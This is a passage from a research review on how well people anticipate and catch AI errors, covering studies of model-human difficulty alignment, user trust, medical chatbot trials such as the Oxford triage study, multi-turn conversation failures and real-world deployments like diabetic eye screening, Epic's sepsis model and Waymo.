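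The exact ceiling is uncertain. Bartoldson and colleagues used only three human labellers and did not have people label the pictures that the model got right. Some of those pictures may also be invalid, which would lower the ceiling. The share of invalid pictures probably also depends on the model under attack. The team cites research by Gaziv and colleagues showing that attacks on robust networks produce pictures that fool people more easily. A developer therefore can't assume that the 90% figure holds for another model or attack.

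### Where people expect mistakes

If models failed only on questions that people find hard, users would know when to be careful. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, use the term "difficulty concordance" for this match between model errors and human difficulty. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as reformatting a list. In a first study with people, they estimated the percentage of people expected to fail each question. For example, they expected 35% to fail at adding 24,427 and 7,120.

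Accuracy fell as questions became harder for people, so people's expectations were useful. But the models still made mistakes at almost every level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly for questions of medium and high difficulty. Models trained to follow instructions declined to answer much less often than the earlier ones, and many of the answers they gave instead were wrong but plausible.

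In a second study, participants judged whether the models' answers were correct. They often accepted wrong answers, even to questions they could recognise as difficult. The models' errors and the participants' oversights were both rare only for easy additions and a range of anagrams, which are simple to check.

Zhou and colleagues recruited mostly non-experts, and their models date from 2020 to 2023. They left out models that use tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques. Later studies cover some of these, with mixed results:

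| Study | Task | Do people and models find the same things hard? |
|---|---|---|
| *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) | Understanding seven kinds of difficult sentence | More so in larger open-weight models |
| *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) | Finding words that fit spelling rules | Partly, but models missed some easy words, such as "data" and "papa", over 92% of the time |
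| *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) | Understanding deliberately obscured code | Moderately in small reasoning models (correlations of 0.30 to 0.47), hardly at all in other small models |
| *The Shared Word* (2026) | Dutch word puzzles | Generally, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items that all three human judgements got wrong |

*Humanity's First Exam* found that models tended to do better on the kinds of question that people did worse on. Kelly and colleagues compared people's accuracy on 315 candidate questions with the accuracy of 18 recent models on the questions kept for the final test. People did worst on mathematical and rule-following questions (76%) and best on visual ones (84%), while the models scored 98% and 83% respectively. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. The mismatch may be smaller in everyday use,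 because the researchers wrote the questions to make models fail, which excluded many that are easy for both.

How hard a question feels to a person therefore seems to predict a model's errors better within one kind of language task than across different kinds. Someone who finds logic puzzles hard and counting easy might check a model's logic and trust its counting, when it would be wiser to check the counting and trust the logic.

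### Trusting a better model with the wrong questions

Users also judge a model by the answers they have already seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) uses the term "human generalisation function" for the way people extend these impressions to new questions. Survey participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered another question and could revise their estimate. The team collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 benchmark tasks.

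For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, so the team increasingly selected pairs likely to change it. A small language model trained on the responses could predict fairly well when people would change their estimates. It predicted a change more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

These generalisations matter because people use them to decide which questions to give a model, so the distribution of questions in use, called Q in the theory section, depends on the model itself. An example from Vafa and colleagues, with invented numbers added, shows how a more accurate model can do worse as a result. Suppose a user has 100 questions and first tries each model on one arithmetic question and one multivariable calculus question. Model A gets the calculus question wrong, so the user trusts it only with arithmetic. Model B gets both right,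 so the user trusts it with all mathematics.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 arithmetic questions | All right | All right |
| 20 on multivariable calculus | All wrong | All right |
| 20 on single-variable calculus | All wrong | All wrong |
| Accuracy on all 100 questions | 60% | 80% |
| Questions the user gives the model | 60 | 100 |
| Right and wrong answers in use | 60 and 0 | 80 and 20 |
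| Accuracy in use | 100% | 80% |

Model B correctly answers every question Model A can, and 20 more. But its user also receives 20 wrong answers and has no reason to suspect them, because multivariable calculus is normally the harder subject. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, this user is better off with Model A. A user who knew about the gap would give Model B only the other 80 questions and get correct answers to all of them.

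Vafa and colleagues consider two imperfect models, neither of which fails every question, where one can answer everything the other can. They prove that for any such pair, some choice of questions makes the better model do worse. The proof doesn't show that real people choose questions this way, so the team compared people's predicted beliefs with the actual answers of eight models. GPT-4 matched those beliefs best (0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1) for users who would rely on a model if they thought it more likely right than wrong. For users who would want to be 99% sure, GPT-4 came last, with 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca 7B came first, with 0.392.

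The difference of 0.013 is very small. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong. The figures imply that people would give both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of being right on those questions. This supports the claim that people can't predict a model's mistakes from one earlier answer more than it supports the claim that stronger models are more misleading. The participants also never chose which questions to give a model, while real users make that choice after seeing many answers.

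### What readers can tell from an answer

Readers might also recognise a wrong answer from the way the model explains it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 people in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers compared the participants' estimates with the models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers. Participants did not see these figures.

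The table gives the discrimination of both, on the same measure that Rabanser and colleagues used for agents. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Model | Internal confidence | Readers of its normal explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' explanations left out useful information that their internal signals contained. Readers' estimates were less well calibrated than the models' internal confidence, and readers mostly overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

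Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers were much less confident in an answer that began with "I am not sure". Both gaps narrowed when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. The researchers estimated this effect by selecting responses in which the two happened to match, and did not build a system that adjusted its wording.

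Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants judge its answers, but it did not make their own answers more accurate. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants gave their own answer after reading the model's, and 82% of the time they chose the same one. When they chose differently, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, so they could do little to correct a mistake even if they suspected one. An expert, or someone who could look up the answer, might have benefited more.

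Most evidence on 2026 models is about the models rather than their readers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews earlier measurements and finds that models' confidence typically has a discrimination (how well it separates correct answers from wrong ones) of 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. This is too low to filter out errors without losing many correct answers. In one of its examples, reducing the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of the correct answers. Readers would therefore still see many confident mistakes even if models' wording matched their confidence perfectly.

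Kelly and colleagues also used a language model to identify expressions of doubt in wrong answers. Anthropic's models hedged on 39% of the prompts they failed, Google's on 14% and OpenAI's on 7%. The team did not count hedges in correct answers, so it is unclear from these figures whether the models hedge more often when they are wrong.

### How far people can serve as the standard

Human judgement is the only possible standard for some questions, such as whether a picture altered by an attack still shows a horse. But people differ, and an average can hide this. Only about half of the 315 candidate questions for *Humanity's First Exam* were solved by all four human raters. Hu and colleagues' limits likewise describe a group of people, some of whom may have seen much better than others. A system that replaces a careful driver arguably needs a stricter limit than the average participant would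 set.

Different people also make the same mistakes. When one question asked about an event that never happened, three of the four raters named a real treaty, so an answer key based on the majority would have marked the correct answer wrong. Kelly and colleagues avoided this by writing reference answers independently of the raters. A reviewer attributed 244 of the raters' 248 wrong answers to human error.

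The strongest objection to using human accuracy as the target is that machines now outperform people on many tasks. The raters were least accurate on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Where formal rules or a measurement can settle the answer, that target would be too low. The same applies to perception, since a car shouldn't overlook a pedestrian just because a driver couldn't see them through the fog. *A design of human-like robust AI machines in object identification* (Hu and Dong, 2021) defines "human-like robustness" as the part of robustness that machines share with people, which would leave out this kind of advantage. The requirement for frosty pictures is more sensible because it sets only a minimum.

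Human expectations still matter when a model is more accurate than its users, because users decide which tasks to hand over and which answers to check. A model that solves every logic puzzle but miscounts the keys on a ring will mislead people who assume counting is easier. Developers can reduce this risk by fixing the counting errors or warning users about them. They would also need to measure expectations repeatedly, because Vafa and colleagues note that people's generalisations may change as they learn what these models can do.

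## Experiments in which people use the system

To find out how well people and a model do a job together, researchers have to give people a task and let them use the model for it. Testing the model and its users separately doesn't show this. In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, so a clear difference in results is probably due to the model rather than to differences between the people.

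Health advice is an obvious subject for such experiments. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how well chatbots judge the urgency of symptoms, cites a poll by the health policy organisation KFF, which found that 32% of American adults had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a healthcare provider.

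### The Oxford medical study

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, and agreed on the right response to each. Participants worked through up to two scenarios, imagining that they had the symptoms at home. They chose one of five responses: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the hospital emergency department or an ambulance. They also named the medical conditions behind their choice, and this answer counted as correct if at least one condition was on a list that four other doctors had drawn up.

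Three groups chatted with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. The team collected 600 answers from each group.

When the models received the scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right response about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as those of the participants with a chatbot. All groups tended to underestimate how urgent their case was.

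### Where the right answers went missing

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations to see how often the model had mentioned a relevant condition.

| A relevant condition appeared in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

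Between 18 and 32 percentage points were lost because the model no longer suggested a relevant condition. For every model, even more were lost between the conversation and the participant's answer.

Participants often left out important details. Of the 30 conversations the team read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of these, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest anything else.

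The models also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, the model started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones as the participant gave more details. In two others, it focused on a side issue, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia.

Two participants with the brain-bleed scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told one to go to emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as an example of inconsistency, but only the participant who got the right advice had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a typical warning sign of a brain bleed. GPT-4o therefore had some reason to answer them differently. The advice to lie down was still dangerous, because the remaining symptoms also fit meningitis, which was on the doctors' list for this scenario.

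Participants were poor at picking out the good suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, and participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. They would have done almost as well by choosing at random from the model's suggestions. One Oxford participant explained that the AI "seemed pretty confident". These results fit those of Steyvers and colleagues, whose readers could hardly tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

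The scoring may exaggerate the difference between models and participants. An answer counted as correct if it included one matching condition, and wrong conditions were not penalized, so listing more conditions improved the chance of being marked correct. When choosing what to do, such as calling an ambulance, models and participants each gave exactly one answer, and the gap was much smaller. For Llama 3, it was not statistically significant.

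### The preformulation gap

Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* that most tests of medical AI skip the stage in which a doctor asks questions before giving advice. Exam questions come with the relevant facts, whereas a patient may write only that they are throwing up and that it is maybe food poisoning. Hua and colleagues use the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between such a message and a problem that a clinician can work with. They cite a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis in 66 cases.

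A test in July 2026 used four written cases that begin with a vague message and reveal the danger later. In one case, a vomiting patient turns out to have diabetes and to have skipped an insulin injection, which can be life-threatening. The messages were sent to three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that resemble the companies' consumer chatbots. In 9 of 12 conversations, the first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. No model asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication in its first reply. With a short instruction to ask the most important questions first, none of the 12 first replies gave self-care advice, but only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication.

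The models' replies were more cautious when the patient wrote "chest hurt". All three began with warning signs and included questions for the patient. The risk therefore seems greatest when the symptoms of a serious illness sound harmless.

These examples can't show how common the problem is. The team chose cases likely to produce the mistake, ran each case on each model once with the instruction and once without it, and scored the replies partly on behaviour that the instruction had asked for. Giving advice before asking questions also isn't always unsafe. Even without the instruction, 8 of the 12 first replies asked at least three questions about urgency, and the models corrected 8 of 9 dangerous plans once the patient mentioned them.

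The preformulation gap could explain why the models in the Oxford study mentioned a relevant condition less often in conversation, but not why participants then left so many correct suggestions out of their answers.

### Objections and newer studies

Bean and colleagues collected the Oxford study's data between August and October 2024, so the three models were already old when the study was published some 16 months later. They expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether users would benefit.

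The participants were also only pretending to be ill. They had to find the important details in a description that deliberately included unimportant ones, whereas real patients can feel their own symptoms. But real patients may also be frightened, or in too much pain to write a careful message, so it is hard to say whether they would do better or worse.

The choice of control group affects what the results mean. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a response, and no group had to rely on its own judgement alone. The trial therefore doesn't fully support the statement in Bean and colleagues' online summary that people "are better off using online searches or their own judgment". The controls also had access to the NHS website, so the study compared chatbots with a good alternative. Chatbots might look better in a country where people don't have a good alternative.

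The physician Sumant Ranji is similarly firm in UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a response to the Oxford study and related research. Ranji advises patients not to use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage for now, and writes that human clinicians are still better than chatbots at real-world triage. The Oxford study can't confirm that clinicians are better, because its doctors wrote the scenarios and the answer key but did not talk to any participants.

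A much larger experiment addresses the role-playing and, in part, the age of the models. In *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), 13,917 users of the Fitbit app described their own symptoms to an AI agent between June 2025 and April 2026. The experiment randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the agent, all built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, using either the standard questions that medical students learn or questions the agent chose.

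The interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average, measured by whether the five most likely diagnoses included the one the participant later reported receiving from a clinician. Standard questions and the agent's own questions led to similar accuracy (78% and 72%, not a statistically significant difference). This is good evidence that asking questions lets chatbots recover some of the information users leave out.

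Breda and colleagues scored the agent's list, not what the user concluded from it. In the Oxford study, more correct answers were lost at that step. The experiment also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the agents were more useful than a web search. Clinicians who read the same conversations produced less accurate lists than the agents, but they couldn't ask questions of their own. Nearly all the researchers worked at Google, which makes Gemini and Fitbit.

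Tests without users suggest that newer models still have trouble early in a case. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, gave 21 models 29 published cases in stages, starting with age, sex and symptoms. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, the models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, all got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time, but they failed to give an appropriate list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time.

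ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, also misjudged the urgency of written cases in a 2026 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, cited in *CARE-Bench*. The product recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too urgent in 64.8% of cases suitable for home care.

A trial in China is closer to a replication of the Oxford study. The registry entry for Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* lists 6,360 participants and a completion date of July 2025. According to the trial summary on Syfrah, participants first answer without help and then use either DeepSeek or a search engine. The results should therefore show how a chatbot compares with both no help and a search engine, though DeepSeek's models from that time are no longer current either.

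### When the details arrive one at a time

Users in fields other than medicine also reveal what they need bit by bit. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split 600 complete instructions for tasks such as programming, database queries and maths problems into small pieces. In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long Jay needs to have 60. Eight melt every hour, so Jay gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. A model that answers before it receives the detail about melting will give three hours.

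A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per message. Fifteen models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 39% lower on average than when they received the whole instruction at once. When the researchers listed the same pieces in a single message, performance stayed at 95% of the original level, so the rewording was not the main problem.

Laban and Hayashi ran every test ten times to separate a model's ability from its reliability. When users gave the details gradually over a conversation, a model's good runs (the 90th percentile) were only 16% worse, but the gap between its good and bad runs (the 90th and 10th percentiles) more than doubled, to about 50 points. Models tended to guess missing details, answer too early and then build on their own wrong answers. Repeating all the details in one final message raised GPT-4o's average on four of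 the tasks from 59% to 77%, compared with 93% when it received complete instructions at the start. It may help users of such a model to start again with everything in a single message.

Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *MedRoundsQA*, found a similar drop in simulated medical consultations. They turned 1,387 exam and journal cases into patient records and had a language model play each patient, answering questions strictly from the record. The accuracy of 15 models fell by 13 to 39 points when they interviewed the patient instead of reading the record. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 67% to 32%. At least 90% of the models' questions were relevant, but they covered only 10% to 37% of the record, and continuing the interview beyond 6 to 12 turns didn't help. Accuracy also differed by 7 to 8 points between patients who expressed themselves like people with the least education and those who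 expressed themselves like people with the most, although the medical facts were identical.

The two studies found different weaknesses. The models that Mohamed and colleagues tested often did not ask for the information they needed, while those in Laban and Hayashi's tests did badly even though the simulated user would eventually have told them everything. Laban and Hayashi think real conversations go worse, because people wander off the subject and may never mention a crucial detail. But people can also notice and correct a wrong assumption. When Llama 3 misread the symptoms of kidney stones in the Oxford study, one participant steered it back to the right conclusion.

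### Exams and simulated users as substitutes for people

Simulated users are cheap and do not tire, and benchmarks such as τ-bench already use them. Bean and colleagues checked whether exam questions or simulated patients would have predicted their results.

The researchers first gave the three models 236 medical exam questions about the conditions in the ten scenarios. The models mostly reached the pass mark of about 60%. In several cases a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the participants using it succeeded on the matching scenario. Scores on the exam questions were largely unrelated to how well participants did.

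The team then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real participants. They were also more uniform than real people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right response or none did. Scenarios that were easier for simulated patients were only slightly easier for people when choosing a response, and no easier when naming conditions. With ten scenarios per model, these estimates are imprecise and a moderate relationship remains possible, but a developer would need a strong one to do without human testers.

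In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) made the same comparison with questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. Online participants answered questions about maths, physics or moral judgements by chatting in their own words with GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers collected over 7,000 conversations about 396 questions. They also gave each model every complete question 50 times without a user.

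The difference in accuracy between the models shrank when people used them. On its own, GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama. The difference was 9 points for people who went straight to the chatbot and 5 points for those who first tried the question themselves. A company that chose between the two by their benchmark scores might pay for a larger model and gain little accuracy in use.

Part of the reason is that users lowered GPT-4o's accuracy and sometimes raised Llama's. With a user, GPT-4o was less accurate than on its own for 57% of questions and more accurate for 15%. Llama was less accurate for 39% and more accurate for 44%, because users caught some of its many mistakes. Only about a third of the conversations resembled a benchmark test, with the user copying the question almost exactly, the model answering it and the user accepting the answer.

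Chang and colleagues also looked at conversations that ended in a wrong answer to a question GPT-4o always got right by itself. GPT-4o had given the correct answer in only 36% of them. In the rest it had been wrong or unclear, often because the user had left out important information. Most of these failures therefore happened before the user had seen a correct answer, whereas the Oxford participants more often went wrong at the final step, when choosing an answer. The format may explain the difference, since matching a clear answer to one of four options is easier than picking the right illness from several plausible ones.

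Training a simulator on real conversations made it more realistic. Before training, it had made too few human mistakes. Chang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on conversations covering 60% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The correlation between simulated and real accuracy on each question rose from 0.41 to 0.63 for users of GPT-4o, and from 0.39 to 0.65 for users of Llama. But Llama's own accuracy without a user already had a correlation of 0.61 with its users' accuracy, so the simulator added very little for Llama. The training conversations also came from the same group of people and covered the same kinds of question as the test, so a developer of a medical chatbot would have to collect new conversations.

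### Experienced users and familiar work

On the maths questions in ChatBench, people using GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which statistically combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved making decisions, such as spotting fake reviews, and results were better when people used AI to create something. People and AI together also tended to do better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A person adds something only by knowing when to overrule the system, which is difficult for someone weaker in the subject than the system.

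Most of the systems in those experiments predate today's chatbots, and participants in this kind of research usually have little experience with the task. The Oxford participants each saw at most two scenarios and received £2.25 whether or not they chose correctly. They never found out about their mistakes, so they couldn't learn from them. People who ask a chatbot about their own health every month might get better at using it, or might start to trust it too much.

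In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied 16 experienced programmers, who supplied 246 tasks from large open-source projects to which they had contributed for years. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. They took 19% longer when AI tools were allowed, although they had expected to save 24% of their time and afterwards still believed they had saved 20%. Familiarity with the work therefore did not make them good judges of whether the tools helped. The study covered only 16 people and one generation of tools, so the slowdown itself can't be generalised to other programmers or later models.

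METR began a follow-up with newer tools in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the original group took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, but both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because the experiment missed some of the people and tasks for which AI was most useful. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

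Other fields may face the same problem as people get used to AI. Researchers can still randomly assign every participant to one of several versions of the same system, as Breda and colleagues did with SymptomAI. That shows which version works better, but not whether people would be better off without any of them.

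## Evidence from systems in use

Most experiments put people in situations the researchers designed. Records from clinics, roads and software projects cover real situations, including conditions nobody thought to test. But these records rarely include a control group, and many come from the company that makes the system.

### Eye screening in Thailand and India

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if the damage isn't caught in time. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 MIT Technology Review article. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, a process that could take up to ten weeks. Google had built a system that detected signs of the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could in principle return a result within ten minutes.

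*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) draws on observations of and interviews with nurses who used the system in 11 Thai clinics. The system had been trained on high-quality images and rejected any image below a set standard. The nurses screened dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. The system also needed an internet connection, and one nurse said a slow connection had limited the clinic to screening ten patients in two hours.

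The accuracy figure covers only pictures the system accepts, so these problems don't contradict it. Rejecting poor pictures prevents some wrong diagnoses, but each rejection meant another trip, which is hardest for people without a car or paid time off. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes a remedy that left the model unchanged. Eye specialists reviewed the rejected pictures alongside the patients' medical records before deciding who needed to travel.

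A larger Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), had good results among 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The system found 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while the specialists who re-read every picture found 84.8%. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients. The study left out people whose eyes the staff could not photograph, so it can't show how well the service worked for them.

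The same system has since screened more than 600,000 people in India. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a random sample of 4,537 pictures from 45 sites. Among pictures clear enough to grade, the system recognised 97.0% of severe cases. It rated the remaining four as moderate, which still led to a referral. But it rejected 20.9% of all pictures as ungradable, while the eye doctors who checked them rejected 13.1%. Developers can lower the system's share by relaxing the quality standard, but this risks more wrong diagnoses.

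Several of the researchers worked for Google. The team kept only pictures on which three eye doctors reached a consensus, which may have removed some of the hardest cases. Even so, few companies publish any check of this kind after release.

### A sepsis alarm outside its developer's tests

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports a later test by University of Michigan researchers on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis.

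Epic had reported that its model scored 0.76 to 0.83 at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without, but the Michigan team found a score of 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). It raised an alarm for 6,971 patients, of whom only 843 (12%) had sepsis. Just 183 of those 843 had not received antibiotics in time, and these were the patients for whom an alarm could have made the most difference.

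Much of the gap came from different definitions. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified cases from billing records and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician responded, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and excluded scores produced after that response. An alarm that goes off after a doctor has ordered treatment can look accurate without helping anyone. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not useful to hospitals or patients.

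The model does not score 0.63 everywhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites external tests of the first version with scores from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined three studies and found a score of 0.65.

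Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits in four health systems. For each system, they set the alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

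| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Discrimination | Alert threshold (0 to 100) | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site. But Michigan needs a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its sepsis cases, so it would catch fewer if it used Emory's threshold of 37. MetroHealth had the best discrimination, but a smaller share of its alarms were correct than at Oregon because sepsis was much rarer among MetroHealth's patients. This difference in prevalence is an example of label shift.

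The figures also leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model can't score them reliably. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. The model may also have influenced the answers it was scored against, because the researchers counted a case as sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, which an alarm might prompt them to do. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch to the new version, so this effect was probably small. The study did not address whether the alarms save lives.

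As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations used the second version, and more than 100 still used the first.

### A medical chatbot with a doctor watching

Newer medical systems talk to patients directly. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested Google's chatbot AMIE at a Boston clinic between April and November 2025. AMIE interviewed 100 adults up to five days before an urgent care appointment and gave them a list of possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor. Another doctor watched every conversation live and could stop any that became dangerous or distressing.

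No doctor had to stop a conversation. Eight weeks after the appointments, a panel used medical records to decide the final diagnosis for each of the 98 patients who attended. AMIE had listed that diagnosis in its top seven suggestions for 90% of patients, in its top three for 75% and first for 56%. Independent doctors rated its diagnoses about as highly as those of the clinic's doctors and nurse practitioners, but considered its treatment plans less practical and less cost-effective.

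The comparison with the clinic's staff is less informative than it looks, because most of them could read AMIE's conversation first. In 57% of their surveys, these staff said it had definitely or probably changed what they did. AMIE may also have influenced the final diagnoses. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis, so the panel relied on clinical judgement, often that of a doctor who had seen AMIE's list. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher for these patients, though they may have had simpler illnesses.

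All patients used AMIE, so the study can't show whether it made their care better or worse than a normal appointment. A hundred conversations are also too few to rule out rare dangers. If one conversation in 40 required a doctor to step in, there would be an 8% chance of seeing none in 100 (0.975¹⁰⁰). The clinic had excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints, as well as people who had only a phone to chat on. Halfway through, the team switched to a smaller, faster model because the original had become too slow, so each model had only about 50 conversations.

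The study shows that a chatbot supervised by a doctor can collect a useful history from patients describing their own symptoms, which the Oxford experiment could not test. Patients who use a chatbot at home do not have this supervision.

### Fewer crashes and a freeway ban

Driverless cars have a much longer record. Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service in several American cities, analysed more than 270 million miles that its cars had driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It found that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 185 instead of about 1,026. They had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, which implies about three instead of 58.

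On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes two incidents: three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. The department said that cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections. Waymo replied that nobody was hurt on Highway 101 and that there were no collisions.

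The good crash record and the ban can both be justified, because they concern different things. A car that drives into a construction zone without hitting anyone does not add to the crash count, however close it comes to a road worker. The crash record is also limited evidence about freeway safety. Waymo's safety page, in a version with data up to December 2025, compared its cars with human crash rates on surface streets. The company had begun freeway operations in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

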